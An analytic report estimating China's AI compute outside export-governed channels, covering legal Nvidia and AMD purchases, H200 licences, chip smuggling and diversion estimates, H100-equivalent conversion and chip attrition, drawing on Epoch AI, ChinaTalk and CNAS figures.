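# How much AI compute China could assemble outside governed channels, and how it compares with frontier training

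## What is counted, and in what unit

Training a large AI model takes many thousands of specialised chips working together for weeks or months. The calculating capacity of these chips is called compute. American companies, mainly Nvidia, design nearly all the AI chips in the world's data centres, and since October 2022 the US government has restricted sales of the fastest ones to China. The effect of those restrictions on what Chinese developers can train depends on how much compute China can get despite them.

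Governments have several tools for controlling AI chips. A licence requirement lets officials refuse a sale, and a reporting duty obliges a cloud company to disclose who rents its machines. Governance features, which are functions built into a chip or its firmware, would let an outside party verify where the chip is or limit its use. Each tool works at a particular point and misses any chip that never passes that point. A licence rule from 2022 does not cover a chip sold in 2021. A location check in Nvidia's next generation of chips would be missing from the previous generation and from all chips made by the Chinese company Huawei. A cloud company that does not know its customer's real identity cannot report it. The ungoverned pool is all the compute a state could use that the authorities behind a given set of controls cannot see, limit or switch off. If the pool is large enough to train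 a frontier model, i.e. one that matches the best anywhere, controls on the remaining chips can make the training slower or more expensive but cannot prevent it.

Policy arguments already depend on estimates of China's compute. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, argues that the United States has room to slow its own frontier development because its real advantage over China is about nine times the compute. If the Chinese figure were twice as large and the American one unchanged, that ratio would fall to four and a half. An error of that size is quite possible. *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, a long estimate in ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy, expresses confidence in the total only to within an order of magnitude. It also complains that any verdict on the export controls is guesswork without a credible number.

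Compute reaches China through four channels. Chinese companies have bought foreign chips, mostly from Nvidia, when US rules allowed it. Smugglers have brought in forbidden chips, often by diversion, in which a permitted buyer passes the chips on to a forbidden one. Huawei and some smaller Chinese firms make their own chips. Chinese companies also rent capacity in data centres abroad and use it over the network, which is known as remote access.

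This report examines China because no other country outside the United States has nearly as much AI compute. According to *Geopolitics of AI*, an overview by the research institute Epoch AI, 72% of the AI compute sold or made since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips China makes itself. China is also the main target of the US controls, and the only state whose compute supply outside governed channels has a substantial public literature. American writers on the subject often use the US policy term "adversary" for China, as ChinaTalk does in asking for better ways to monitor it. The calculations don't depend on that label, and an analyst could do the same ones for any other state.

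### Three meanings of "ungoverned"

Compute "outside governed channels" can mean three different things, and the totals differ severalfold depending on which one an estimator uses.

The narrowest count, the illicit count, covers only chips acquired in breach of the law. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates chips physically moved into China in violation of US export controls, and excludes whatever Chinese customers use abroad. Epoch AI notes that selling an export-controlled chip inside China is not an offence there, so vendors look for customers fairly openly and reporters have been able to count some of these vendors.

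A wider count, the possession count, includes every chip in the state's possession that has no governance features, however it got there. Nvidia built the H800 for the Chinese market after the first export controls, with roughly the arithmetic speed of its flagship H100 but a slower connection to other chips, which kept it within the rules. Chinese firms could buy it lawfully until October 2023, so an H800 bought that summer is not in the illicit count. It is in the possession count because it sits in a Chinese data centre where no American official can locate it, limit its use or turn it off. The possession count also includes any A100, the H100's predecessor, that a Chinese firm bought before October 2022, and every Ascend, Huawei's own line of AI chips.

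The broadest definition covers all compute the state can use, including rented capacity. ChinaTalk's total measures access in this sense, adding chips inside China to chips that Chinese users can reach remotely. Rented capacity is only partly ungoverned, because a data centre's owner can cut off a tenant and a government with power over the owner can require it to do so. US rules still generally permitted such renting in April 2026, but in November the Commerce Department issued a rule against it, as Bresnick (2026) reports in *Data centers full of U.S. chips are serving Chinese AI models*. A tenant that rents through a front company may still escape that rule.

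The right count depends on the question. The illicit count measures how well customs officers and prosecutors are doing, but it is a poor guide to China's total strength. Anyone designing governance features for chips needs the possession count, because the chips it covers will still be running when the first chips with such features arrive. The access count is the relevant one for what China could train this year, though China could lose the rented part at short notice. On ChinaTalk's figures, the access count is about six times the illicit count.

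Some chips fit more than one category. According to Epoch AI's report on Huawei's prospects, Huawei used a shell company in 2024 to buy roughly $500 million worth of processed silicon wafers from TSMC, the Taiwanese manufacturer. An Ascend 910C assembled in China may therefore contain silicon that Huawei obtained by circumventing the controls. Epoch AI and ChinaTalk both count such chips as Chinese production. This convention is reasonable, and it produces a lower illicit count than a strict reading of the law would.

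### Stock, flow, ownership and access

A stock is the compute in hand at a given date, and a flow is the compute added over a period. The two are easy to confuse when the numbers are close. Epoch AI expects Huawei alone to produce chips equivalent to about 880,000 H100s in 2026, which is a flow. ChinaTalk's figure of about 904,000 H100s is a stock, covering all the Chinese-made chips sold so far by every firm it could find specifications for.

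Josh You found in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* that the compute of the chips sold worldwide each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Emberson estimates in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* that the total stock has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. If sales keep growing 2.5-fold a year, the last twelve months account for about 60% of all the compute ever sold (1 − 1/2.5), and the last two years for about 84%.

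For this reason Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, the database that much of the literature draws on, can add up sales without subtracting chips that have since gone out of service. This shortcut is a little less reliable for China, where controls have slowed the arrival of new chips and Nvidia does not service smuggled ones. ChinaTalk does not subtract burnt-out chips either. Epoch AI also counts chips on delivery, some time before their owners install them and switch them on. Both practices somewhat overstate the number of working chips.

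Ownership also complicates the count, because many developers train on chips that belong to someone else. OpenAI gets most of its compute from Microsoft, Oracle and the cloud company CoreWeave, and Anthropic gets most of its compute from Google and Amazon. Epoch AI therefore warns that its ownership data do not track usage. Its *AI Chip Users Documentation* describes separate estimates of the compute that developers use. If a Beijing laboratory rents a Singaporean firm's chip in a Malaysian data centre, the chip is foreign by location and ownership but Chinese by use.

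China's share of the world's AI compute depends heavily on what is counted. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) puts the share owned by Chinese companies at just over 5% at the end of 2025. That figure covers Nvidia, AMD and Huawei chips that mainland customers bought, but excludes smuggled chips and rented capacity. The 10% quoted earlier is the share located in China, which Epoch AI derived from customs records and data on domestic production. ChinaTalk's total, which includes rented capacity, is 14% of the world stock it cites. The three figures also differ in date and method, so definitions do not explain the whole spread, but it would be a mistake to read the difference between 5% and 14% as growth.

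### The H100-equivalent

Adding up chips of different makes and generations requires a common measure. Epoch AI and ChinaTalk both use the H100-equivalent, or H100e, which expresses any collection of chips as a number of Nvidia H100s, the most widely used AI chip of 2023 and 2024:

H100e = (peak speed of the chip ÷ peak speed of the H100) × number of chips

Speed here means arithmetic operations per second. A FLOP is one operation on decimal numbers, and the H100's peak is 1,979 trillion FLOP per second in dense 8-bit arithmetic. "8-bit" means that each number takes up eight binary digits. "Dense" means that the chip carries out every multiplication, without skipping zeros as it does for the higher speeds that manufacturers advertise. Using fewer bits makes numbers less precise but faster to process, and Epoch AI's *Machine learning hardware* records that developers have been moving towards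 shorter formats. Epoch AI chose the 8-bit format because the major laboratories now widely use it for both training and inference (running a finished model).

Google's TPUv7, for example, is about 2.3 times as fast as an H100 by this measure, so a million of them equal 2.3 million H100e. The conversion rates for the chips that matter most for China are below. Those for the A100, H20 and Ascend 910C are calculated from ChinaTalk's chip counts and H100e values.

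| Chip | Maker | H100e per chip | Chips needed for 100,000 H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| H20 | Nvidia | 0.15 | about 670,000 |
| A100 | Nvidia | 0.32 | about 320,000 |
| Ascend 910C | Huawei | 0.77 | about 130,000 |
| H800 | Nvidia | 1.0 | 100,000 |
| B200 | Nvidia | 2.5 | 40,000 |

Chips vary so much in performance that a chip count alone is a poor measure of total compute. A shipment of B200s carries about seventeen times the compute of an equal number of H20s. An estimator who knows only how many chips moved has to guess the mix, and that guess affects the total. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, estimated that roughly 140,000 chips were smuggled into China in 2024. ChinaTalk assumed they were almost all H100s and the closely related H200s, and so counted them as 140,000 H100e. But about a third of the chips in the CNAS estimate were A100s, and Epoch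 AI, using that mix, converts the same estimate to about 103,000 H100e.

Epoch AI rates the H100 in an 8-bit format that the Ascend 910C does not support, so it calculates the Ascend's conversion factor at 16 bits, dividing the chip's speed by the H100's 989 trillion operations per second. ChinaTalk names conversion factors, especially Huawei's, as a main source of uncertainty in its figure for Chinese-made chips.

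### Two versions of the unit

Chips can also be rated by total processing power, or total processing performance, which is a chip's speed multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it processes, taken at the precision where the product is highest. For the H100, 1,979 trillion operations per second at 8 bits gives about 15,800, and 989 trillion at 16 bits gives the same. US export rules set their thresholds in this unit. The Institute for Progress (IFP), another Washington think tank, puts the H100 and H200 at almost ten times the current limit.

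That agreement is typical because halving the bit length usually doubles the speed, which leaves the product of the two unchanged. Analysts then get the same result whichever version of the H100e they use. For example, Huawei's Ascend 950 performs one quadrillion operations per second at eight bits and two quadrillion at four, so it counts as about half an H100 at either length.

Nvidia's B300 is an exception because its peak speed at four bits is well over double its speed at eight. At eight bits it is worth about 2.5 H100e, like the B200. At four bits it peaks at 13.5 quadrillion operations per second, which multiplied by four gives a total processing power of 54,000, or 3.4 times the H100's. The same fleet of 320,000 B300s is therefore 0.8 million H100e by 8-bit speed and about 1.1 million by total processing power. An analyst who took the 4-bit peak to be 15 quadrillion would get 3.8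 H100e per chip and 1.2 million for the fleet.

Published work does not always make clear which version it uses. Epoch AI's report on Huawei describes its H100e figures as total processing power in the main text but as dense 8-bit speed in a footnote. The discrepancy doesn't matter for Huawei's chips but could for Nvidia's. For the B300, the two versions differ by a factor of about 1.4. This is nearly as large as the statistical uncertainty in many of Epoch AI's sales estimates, whose 90% intervals (ranges the estimator believes have a 90% chance of containing the true value) mostly extend a factor of about 1.5 either side of the median.

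The choice of version affects the four channels differently. A100s, H20s and Ascends have the same value under both, but smuggled and rented chips include the newest Nvidia models and can count for at least a third more under total processing power. American fleets hold far more of those models, so switching to total processing power may raise China's total but lower its share. The 8-bit version seems better for estimating training capacity as long as laboratories train mainly at eight bits, because 4-bit speed does not help a training run that does not use it.

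Other estimates are given in units of power. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) reports that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips have ended up in China. Converting this to H100e requires knowing the chip models, since newer chips do more arithmetic per watt. It also requires knowing whether the figure is the rated power draw of the chips or the draw of the whole data centre, which Epoch AI puts at roughly twice as much.

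### What the unit leaves out

A chip reaches its specified peak speed only when data arrive fast enough to keep its arithmetic units busy, which depends on memory, networking and software.

The formula fits the H20 poorly. Nvidia designed the chip after the US tightened its rules in October 2023, giving it about 15% of the H100's speed but unusually high memory bandwidth, the rate at which a chip moves data to and from its memory. A hundred H20s count as fifteen H100s under the formula, but according to ChinaTalk, a single H20 is arguably more powerful than an H100 for inference.

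This is because a language model produces text in two stages. It first processes the user's whole prompt at once, which takes a lot of arithmetic for each byte of data. Then it writes the answer one fragment at a time, and for each fragment the chip must read the model's weights (the numbers that make up the model) from memory again. Memory bandwidth therefore limits the speed of the second stage, and much of the chip's arithmetic capacity sits idle.

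Huawei's Ascend 950 allows a cleaner comparison because its two variants have the same processor but different memory. Both count as half an H100e, but the 950PR's memory moves 1.6 terabytes per second and the 950DT's moves 4. If a model's weights fill 100 gigabytes and the chip must read all of them for each fragment, a single user gets at most 16 fragments a second from one 950PR and at most 40 from one 950DT.

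Li (2026), in *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance*, proposes an index that covers memory and communication between chips as well as arithmetic. In *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, Li uses this index to show that the world's inference capacity grew 4.6-fold in a year, while 8-bit compute grew only 2.6-fold. The H100e is therefore becoming a less accurate measure of inference capacity as chip design changes.

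The H100e suits training better, since training processes large batches of text together and keeps the arithmetic units busier. Its main omission for training is networking. A frontier run spreads its work over tens of thousands of chips that must constantly exchange results, and they calculate nothing while they wait for one another. The H800 counts as a full H100e because the formula leaves out the one handicap that US rules imposed, the slower connections Nvidia gave the chip to satisfy regulators. The same omission may understate Huawei's capacity. Its CloudMatrix system joins 384 Ascend chips in a single high-speed network, against 72 chips in Nvidia's comparable rack, which makes up for some of the weakness of each chip.

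Software can matter as much as any of this. The research firm SemiAnalysis, whose measurements Epoch AI cites, ran one Nvidia rack with two programs for serving models, keeping the speed for each user the same. Each chip produced 1,920 text fragments per second with one program and 9,228 with the other. Nvidia's programming tools are far more mature than Huawei's, and Epoch AI thinks Ascend chips probably fall further short of their rated speed than Nvidia's do. If so, a million H100e of Ascends would complete less of a training run in a month than a million H100e of Nvidia chips, though nobody outside Huawei and its customers has been able to measure the difference well.

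## Foreign chips that China bought legally

Legal purchases are the easiest of the four channels to count, because the sellers are public companies that must publish their revenue. Nearly all the chips came from Nvidia, and a small number came from AMD. Google and Amazon also design AI chips but use them almost entirely on their own platforms, so ChinaTalk assumes that China has none of these chips. ChinaTalk also found no confirmed Chinese buyer for Intel's Gaudi chips.

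Chinese companies could buy Nvidia's best chip, the A100, until October 2022. For the next year Nvidia sold China the H800 and the A800, a version of the A100. Both had slower connections to comply with the first export controls. Much stricter limits on arithmetic speed ended those sales in October 2023. Nvidia then sold the H20 until the US government stopped it in April 2025, and AMD offered an equivalent, the MI308X. The counts below for each period are from ChinaTalk, which used Epoch AI's data.

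| Chip | Maker | Main period of legal sale | Chips | H100e |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | Nvidia | 2020 to October 2022 | 197,800 | 62,400 |
| MI250X | AMD | to October 2022 | 3,000 | 600 |
| A800 | Nvidia | late 2022 to October 2023 | 121,100 | 38,200 |
| H800 | Nvidia | late 2022 to October 2023 | 116,400 | 116,400 |
| H20 | Nvidia | February 2024 to April 2025 | 1,495,400 | 223,700 |
| MI308X | AMD | from 2024 | 32,500 | 21,500 |
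| Total | | | about 1,966,000 | about 463,000 |

ChinaTalk puts a 90% interval of 395,000 to 570,000 H100e around the total. Three quarters of the chips are H20s, but they supply just under half the compute. The H800s are 6% of the chips and a quarter of the compute, and Chinese firms bought all of them in about a year. Together, the A800 and H800 make up a third of everything China has bought legally on this count, which gives some idea of what the gap in the first controls was worth. (Nvidia would presumably have sold something weaker in their place.)

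### From revenue to chip counts

Nvidia does not publish how many chips it sells to China, so Epoch AI estimates the number from revenue. Nvidia reports its revenue from data-centre computing products every quarter, and its executives comment on which products and regions the money came from. Epoch AI uses those comments to divide each quarter's revenue among chip models, then divides each model's share by an estimated average price. For the second quarter of 2023, for example, it attributes about $315 million to the A800. At $12,000 a chip, that is 26,235 chips, with a range of about 20,000 to 34,000.

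The H20 count is simple enough to reproduce. Nvidia's computing revenue was $102.3 billion in the fiscal year to January 2025, and Epoch AI attributes about 13% of it to the H20:

$102.3 billion × 0.13 ÷ $12,200 ≈ 1.09 million chips

Nvidia sold another $4.6 billion worth of H20s in the spring of 2025. At $11,400 each, that adds about 400,000 chips and brings the total to 1.49 million, almost exactly ChinaTalk's figure. The prices are less certain than this match suggests. Epoch AI's range is $10,000 to $15,000 for 2024 and $10,000 to $13,000 for 2025. Prices at the top of both ranges would mean China bought about 1.24 million H20s, and prices at the bottom would mean about 1.79 million.

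Nvidia has also disclosed figures that can be used to test the method outside China. Jensen Huang, then its chief executive, said that by October 2025 the company had shipped four million Hopper-generation chips (the H100 and H200) and three million from the newer Blackwell generation, excluding China. Epoch AI's model gives 4.3 million Hopper chips, which is 8% too high, and 2.54 million Blackwell chips, which is 15% too low. These errors are small compared with the other uncertainties in China's total.

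China's A100 purchases are harder to estimate than its H20 purchases. Nvidia made the H20 for China, so all H20 revenue is Chinese revenue, but it sold the A100 worldwide, so an estimator has to guess what fraction went to China. Nvidia also began shipping the A100 in June 2020, while Epoch AI's figures for the company start in 2022, so a count based on them could miss a year and a half of sales. ChinaTalk points out that demand for AI chips was low when the A100 appeared, so any gap is probably limited. Even if China bought twice as many A100s as ChinaTalk estimates, the total would rise only to about 525,000 H100e, which is still within the interval.

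ChinaTalk attributes most of the uncertainty in its estimate to the A100. That may be right in proportion to the number of chips, but the H20's price range alone moves the total by about 40,000 H100e in either direction, so the estimates for both chips need a wide margin of error.

One conversion in the table looks wrong. ChinaTalk counts 32,500 MI308Xs as 21,523 H100e, or 0.66 each, more than four times the value of an H20. A chip that fast could not have passed the October 2023 rule, because its total processing power would be about 10,500 and the rule requires a licence for any data-centre chip at 4,800 or above. The rule's lowest limit is about 1,600 on IFP's figures, and the H20, at about 2,400, stays legal only because the rule also depends on processing power per unit of chip area. If the MI308X is worth between 0.15 and 0.30 H100e, AMD's contribution falls to between 5,000 and 10,000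 H100e. The correction takes about 3% off China's legal total, so it matters little unless AMD's sales grow. They might, because Alibaba has a large pending order, which ChinaTalk excludes from its central figure but allows for in the interval.

### The H200 licences

ChinaTalk's count also leaves out the H200, the most powerful chip that the US government has licensed for China. President Trump announced in December 2025 that Nvidia could sell it to approved Chinese customers if the government received 25% of the proceeds. The H200 has more memory than the H100 but the same arithmetic speed, so each one counts as one H100e, nearly as much as seven H20s.

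The Commerce Department put the decision into a rule in January 2026. According to Emerging Technology Observatory's *Acceleration or Autonomy?*, officials would review each application, an outside laboratory would test the chips, and sales to China could not exceed half the number sold to American customers. IFP's *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026) estimated that the rule could permit exports of up to one million chips. Chinese companies had reportedly ordered about two million. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia prepares shipment of 82,000 AI GPUs to China* reported that Nvidia was preparing to deliver as many as 80,000 by mid-February.

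In November, Grunewald (2026) estimated in *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* that only about 40,000 H200s had entered mainland China. Early in the year, he had forecast that exports would probably reach the US cap, which he put at about 890,000 H200-equivalents.

The Chinese government caused most of the delay. The Next Web's *Nvidia’s H200 finally reaches Chinese buyers, though maybe not mainland China* reports that Chinese customs blocked H200s in January. Two weeks later the government conditionally cleared ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent to buy more than 400,000 in total. Nvidia still had not shipped any by May, when the US government licensed about ten Chinese firms to buy up to 75,000 each. Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, said that month that the Chinese government was holding its companies back to keep their investment in the domestic chip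 industry. In mid-July Jeffrey Kessler, a Commerce Department official, told Congress that very few H200s had reached China or Hong Kong.

Substantial deliveries began only after that. ByteDance and Tencent received about 10,000 chips each in the summer, and Beijing told them to keep the hardware outside the mainland. AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026), which carries a Reuters investigation, reports that by November about 600,000 H200s were in storage in Hong Kong, pending Beijing's approval to import them. It also cites a July report in The Information, a technology publication, that Chinese officials might approve fewer than 200,000 in all, for training only, and wanted companies to use Chinese chips for inference.

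Supply then stopped at the American end as well. Colette Kress, who became Nvidia's interim chief executive after Huang resigned in November, said on the 17th that the company was no longer shipping licensed Hopper products to China, after selling $2.4 billion worth there in the quarter to 25 October (Reuters, *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China*, 2026). She gave no reason. The US government had issued new export rules the day before.

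These reports do not fit together well. Epoch AI estimates that a Hopper chip cost $22,000 to $30,000 in 2025, so $2.4 billion would buy between 80,000 and 109,000 chips. That is compatible with 40,000 on the mainland and the rest in Hong Kong, but a stockpile of 600,000 would have cost at least $13 billion. Perhaps Nvidia had not yet booked the sale of most of those chips, or other companies had bought them and moved them to Hong Kong. The two people who gave Reuters the figure may also have been wrong.

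Adding the 40,000 chips on the mainland raises the legal total from 463,000 to about 503,000 H100e. Adding every chip that Nvidia's revenue implies instead raises it to between 540,000 and 570,000. The second figure is better for counting chips in Chinese possession. Hong Kong is outside the mainland's customs border, but mainland engineers can use chips there over the network, and American officials cannot switch off chips in Hong Kong or Shanghai. If the stockpile is real and Beijing releases it, it would add more compute than all the legal purchases in the table and bring the total above one million H100e.

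Beijing's reluctance was partly foreseeable. Washington had reopened sales of the H20 in August 2025 in return for 15% of the revenue, but Nvidia sold only about $50 million worth, or some 4,400 chips, in the following quarter. Large orders never materialised, partly for geopolitical reasons, according to a summary of Nvidia's earnings call by the software company VectorShift. Because the Chinese government could also block purchases and had a domestic industry to protect, neither the American cap on exports nor the volume of orders was a good guide to how many chips would arrive.

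Cautious forecasts can also be misleading. In August 2026 Nvidia's outlook assumed no data-centre computing revenue from China for a quarter in which it then sold $2.4 billion worth there. Outcomes in this channel tend to be near zero or near the cap, depending on a few political decisions, so a single central estimate describes them poorly. If a forecaster in January had thought Beijing equally likely to admit 890,000 chips or none, the average of 445,000 would have been far from either outcome. Two scenarios with a probability for each would have been more useful to a planner.

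The forecast overestimated arrivals on the mainland by a factor of 22. If 600,000 chips really are waiting in Hong Kong, it overestimated exports by less than half, and its larger error was assuming that exported chips would enter the mainland.

The next legal source may be a weaker product, the RTX Pro 5500, a graphics card that complies with the export rules. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent have ordered more than three million of them. Nvidia may fill only 5% to 10% of the orders, according to *Nvidia blames “outdated” curbs as China orders $35bn of RTX PRO 5500s* (Stan, 2026), and Radar Digital's *Nvidia* (2026) puts deliveries by early 2027 in the tens of thousands. If each card matched an H20, 50,000 of them would add 7,500 H100e.

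### How many of the older chips still run

All these figures count chips sold, some of which have since failed or gone out of service. Epoch AI thinks a typical AI chip lasts between three and six years. If every chip that China bought from 2020 to 2023 lasted three years, all of them would be out of service by the end of 2026, and if every chip lasted six, nearly all would still be running.

How long a chip stays in service depends on economics as well as wear. An American cloud company may retire a working chip because a new one does more arithmetic for the same electricity, but a Chinese company that cannot buy the new one has good reason to keep the old one. Mainland prices suggest that this reason is strong. By the end of October 2026, a server with eight H200s cost more than six million yuan there, about three times its price a year earlier, according to a person who spoke to Reuters.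 Old chips remain useful outside China too. On the same 2025 earnings call, Nvidia said its installed chips were fully in use, including those of the A100's generation.

The main disadvantage for Chinese owners is the difficulty of repairs. The H800 has been a restricted chip since October 2023, so Nvidia cannot simply replace a broken one, even though the original sale was lawful. Owners can keep some servers complete by using working parts from broken ones, but the number of chips still falls. According to ChinaTalk, it is unclear how well engineers outside Nvidia can repair its hardware.

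A constant annual loss rate gives a rough idea of the effect. If a fraction *r* of the chips drops out each year, the stock left after *t* years is:

remaining stock = initial stock × (1 − *r*)^*t*

If China lost 10% a year of the 218,000 H100e it had bought by the end of 2023, 196,000 would remain after one year, 176,000 after two and 159,000 by the end of 2026. The table repeats the calculation for two other rates and extends it to the whole legal stock before the H200, treating the H20s and MI308Xs as if they had all arrived at the end of 2024.

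| Assumed annual loss | 2020–2023 chips still running, of 438,000 | Their H100e | Whole legal stock, H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 438,000 | 218,000 | 463,000 |
| 5% | 376,000 | 187,000 | 408,000 |
| 10% | 320,000 | 159,000 | 357,000 |
| 20% | 224,000 | 111,000 | 268,000 |

All the loss rates are assumptions. A rate of 20% corresponds to an average life of about five years, which is within Epoch AI's range. A rate of 10% corresponds to about ten years, which is plausible only if owners run their chips until they break. Even at 10%, the working stock falls below the low end of ChinaTalk's interval, and China would have lost about 105,000 H100e of its legally bought compute, more than twice what the H200s on the mainland have added.

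## Smuggled and diverted chips

Analysts cannot count smuggled chips from revenue, as they do legal sales, because smugglers do not publish accounts. Instead, they estimate the total from the smuggling that has come to light. Epoch AI made the most detailed estimate in April 2026. Its central estimate is that smugglers had moved 660,000 H100e into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central figure is about 40% more than the 463,000 H100e that China had bought legally before the H200 licences, and roughly a third of all China's compute.

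Epoch AI estimates the number of smuggled chips in two ways. One estimate covers diversion, when a chip leaves a lawful supply chain outside China. The other covers resale, when the chip reaches a user inside China, usually through a dealer. Every smuggled chip goes through both steps, so the two estimates should roughly agree. Both cover only finished chips and servers, and leave out any smuggled memory that ends up in Chinese-made chips.

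### From alleged cases to a total

The diversion estimate starts with twelve alleged cases from 2024 and 2025, taken from indictments and press investigations. Epoch AI leaves out attempts known to have failed. The cases add up to about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100e, and two of them account for nine tenths of the compute.

The largest case, at 141,000 H100e, involves Supermicro, an American server maker. US prosecutors accuse several of its employees of diverting $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia servers to a company that passed them on to China. The second largest, at 111,000 H100e, involves chips that Nvidia could not find when it audited Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore. The remaining ten cases total about 30,000 H100e.

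Some of these chips may never have reached China. In the Supermicro case, prosecutors specify only $510 million worth of servers that arrived there, though they also allege that the buyer, reportedly a Bangkok firm, sent most of its servers on to China. Grunewald points out that the servers would have needed over 100 megawatts of data-centre capacity, and Thailand has only a few hundred megawatts in total. Epoch AI assumes that between $1.25 billion and $2.5 billion worth reached China. For Megaspeed, where the evidence is weaker, it assumes anything from none of the 50,000 missing chips to all of them. It then applies a general discount for false or exaggerated reports, treating about 80% of the alleged volume as accurate, with a range of 61% to 94%.

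The last step allows for smuggling that nobody has discovered:

total = alleged compute × share that reached China × accuracy of reports ÷ detection rate

The midpoints of these ranges give a rough estimate. Three quarters of the Supermicro chips, half of the Megaspeed chips and all the others add up to about 191,000 H100e. Taking 80% of that leaves 153,000. If investigators and journalists have discovered a quarter of all smuggling, the total is 153,000 ÷ 0.25, or about 612,000. Epoch AI's simulation, which draws every input at random from its range, gives a lower median of 530,000, with a 90% interval of 180,000 to 1.6 million.

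The detection rate has more influence on the result than any other input, as the table shows.

| Share of smuggling detected | Total if every allegation is true (282,000 H100e) | Total after discounts (153,000 H100e) |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2,820,000 | 1,530,000 |
| 25% | 1,130,000 | 612,000 |
| 60% | 470,000 | 255,000 |
| 80% | 353,000 | 191,000 |

Because the formula divides by the detection rate, errors in the rate change the total most when the rate is low. Lowering it from 25% to 10% adds about 920,000 H100e to the discounted total, while raising it from 25% to 80% removes only about 420,000.

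Epoch AI's main text gives this input a range of 10% to 80% with a median of 25%, but a footnote gives 10% to 60% with a median of 24.5%. The model probably used the footnote's figures. Several of its other inputs follow a lognormal distribution, whose median is the geometric midpoint of its range, and the geometric midpoint of 10% and 60% is 24.5%. The choice between the two ranges changes only the low end of the estimate, by about 60,000 H100e.

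Nobody has measured how much chip smuggling goes undetected, so Epoch AI borrowed detection rates from tax evasion (25%) and corporate fraud (33%). It argues that chip smuggling is easier to detect than drug smuggling because a repeat offender who is caught once leaves records of earlier deals. However, limited enforcement resources are a reason to expect a low detection rate. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (Grunewald and Fist, 2025), the paper behind the CNAS estimate, reports that the US agency in charge of export controls had $55 million for enforcement in 2024 and one officer covering Southeast Asia and Australasia.

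Using a single detection rate for all cases is also a simplification. A 25% rate assumes three undetected H100e for every one in the Supermicro case, yet an operation of that size is presumably harder to hide than a dealer with a few dozen chips. If investigators have found half of the compute that large operations moved but only a tenth of what small ones did, the two large cases would imply a total of 258,000 H100e and the ten small ones 240,000. The sum, 498,000, is close to Epoch AI's median, but small dealers would account for far more of it than under a single rate.

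### Counting the sellers

Dealers inside China can advertise restricted chips, since selling them there is legal. In the summer of 2024, Wall Street Journal reporters found more than 70 distributors online and spoke to 25 of them, and New York Times reporters found nearly 100 shops and spoke to 11. Grunewald and Fist turned such reports into a model, which Epoch AI later adapted for its resale estimate:

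chips smuggled in a year = number of vendors × chips sold per vendor ÷ share of chips that pass through vendors

For 2024, both models use 38 to 150 vendors, each selling 204 to 12,000 chips a year. Epoch AI then divides the vendor total by the share of chips that pass through vendors, because some Chinese companies arrange their own imports. It estimates that share at 82%, with a range of 57% to 96%. The geometric midpoints are about 75 vendors and 1,565 chips each, which gives 118,000 chips through vendors and 144,000 in all.

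Sales per vendor are the weakest part of the estimate. Grunewald and Fist averaged the volumes in news reports and got about 200 chips a year per vendor, the bottom of the range in their model. If that average held for the whole market, 75 vendors would have sold only 15,000 chips. Grunewald and Fist set the top of the range sixty times higher because reporters had also found single deals of 2,000, 2,400 and 4,800 chips, and because large professional sellers may avoid publicity. The large deals make an average of 200 hard to believe, but the evidence does not show how many vendors sell in such quantities.

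Grunewald and Fist also searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 57 listings for servers and 75 for individual chips. Sellers who stated their stock reported an average of about 1,200 chips per server listing and 400 per chip listing. If the other listings had similar stock, about 98,000 chips were on offer in December 2024. Some listings were probably fake, and different sellers may have advertised the same goods. Larger deals probably never appeared on these sites.

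Prices and delivery times also suggest that supply was fairly plentiful in 2024. In the reports that Grunewald and Fist collected, the median markup was about 30% over the manufacturer's price, and buyers waited weeks rather than months. The markup would probably have been much higher if the chips had been scarce.

For 2025, Epoch AI widened its estimate of the number of vendors to between 20 and 200, because fewer reporters had counted them. For April to July, when the US government had stopped H20 sales, it also allowed for much bigger vendors that sold up to 40,000 chips a year. The Financial Times found that smugglers had brought in over $1 billion in Nvidia chips in that period, nearly $400 million of it through one dealer. Epoch AI converts the $1 billion to about 24,000 chips, or 44,000 H100e.

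Epoch AI's simulation varies each vendor's sales separately and adds a shock that affects the whole market at once. Without the shared shock, good and bad years would largely cancel out across the 75 vendors, and the total would look far more certain than it is. Applying a single draw to every vendor would make the total too uncertain. The resale side of the simulation gives a median of 700,000 H100e for the two years together, with a 90% interval of 230,000 to 2.3 million.

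### Combining the two sides

Epoch AI repeatedly draws one value from its diversion estimate and one from its resale estimate and averages them, giving diversion more weight because its cases come with specific quantities. The combined median is 660,000, closer to the resale median of 700,000 than to the diversion median of 530,000, even though diversion has more weight. The combined interval is narrower than that of either estimate.

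To see why, suppose each side is equally likely to be 300,000, 600,000 or 1.5 million, so its median is 600,000. Pairing the sides gives nine equally likely combinations, whose averages in thousands are 300, 450, 450, 600, 900, 900, 1,050, 1,050 and 1,500. The median of these averages is 900,000. It is higher because the high value is further from 600,000 than the low value is, so a pair with one of each averages more than 600,000. Extremes are also rarer, because the average reaches 1.5 million only when both sides are high, which happens in one case out of nine instead of one in three.

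The narrowing is justified only if the errors in the two sides are independent, but the sides share some evidence. Five of the alleged cases count as evidence for both, and the servers in the Financial Times report may overlap with those in the Supermicro indictment. If one side is wrong, averaging it with the other does not make the answer more reliable. An analyst who was unsure which side to trust could instead pick one at random in each round of the simulation. That would give a median between 530,000 and 700,000 and an interval of very roughly 200,000 to 2 million, which seems to reflect the evidence more fairly.

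The difference matters most at the low end, where the combined interval starts at 290,000, higher than either side's own interval does. Epoch AI calls it almost certain that the true total exceeds 300,000, but its diversion estimate alone leaves a fair chance that the total is lower.

### How the estimates compare

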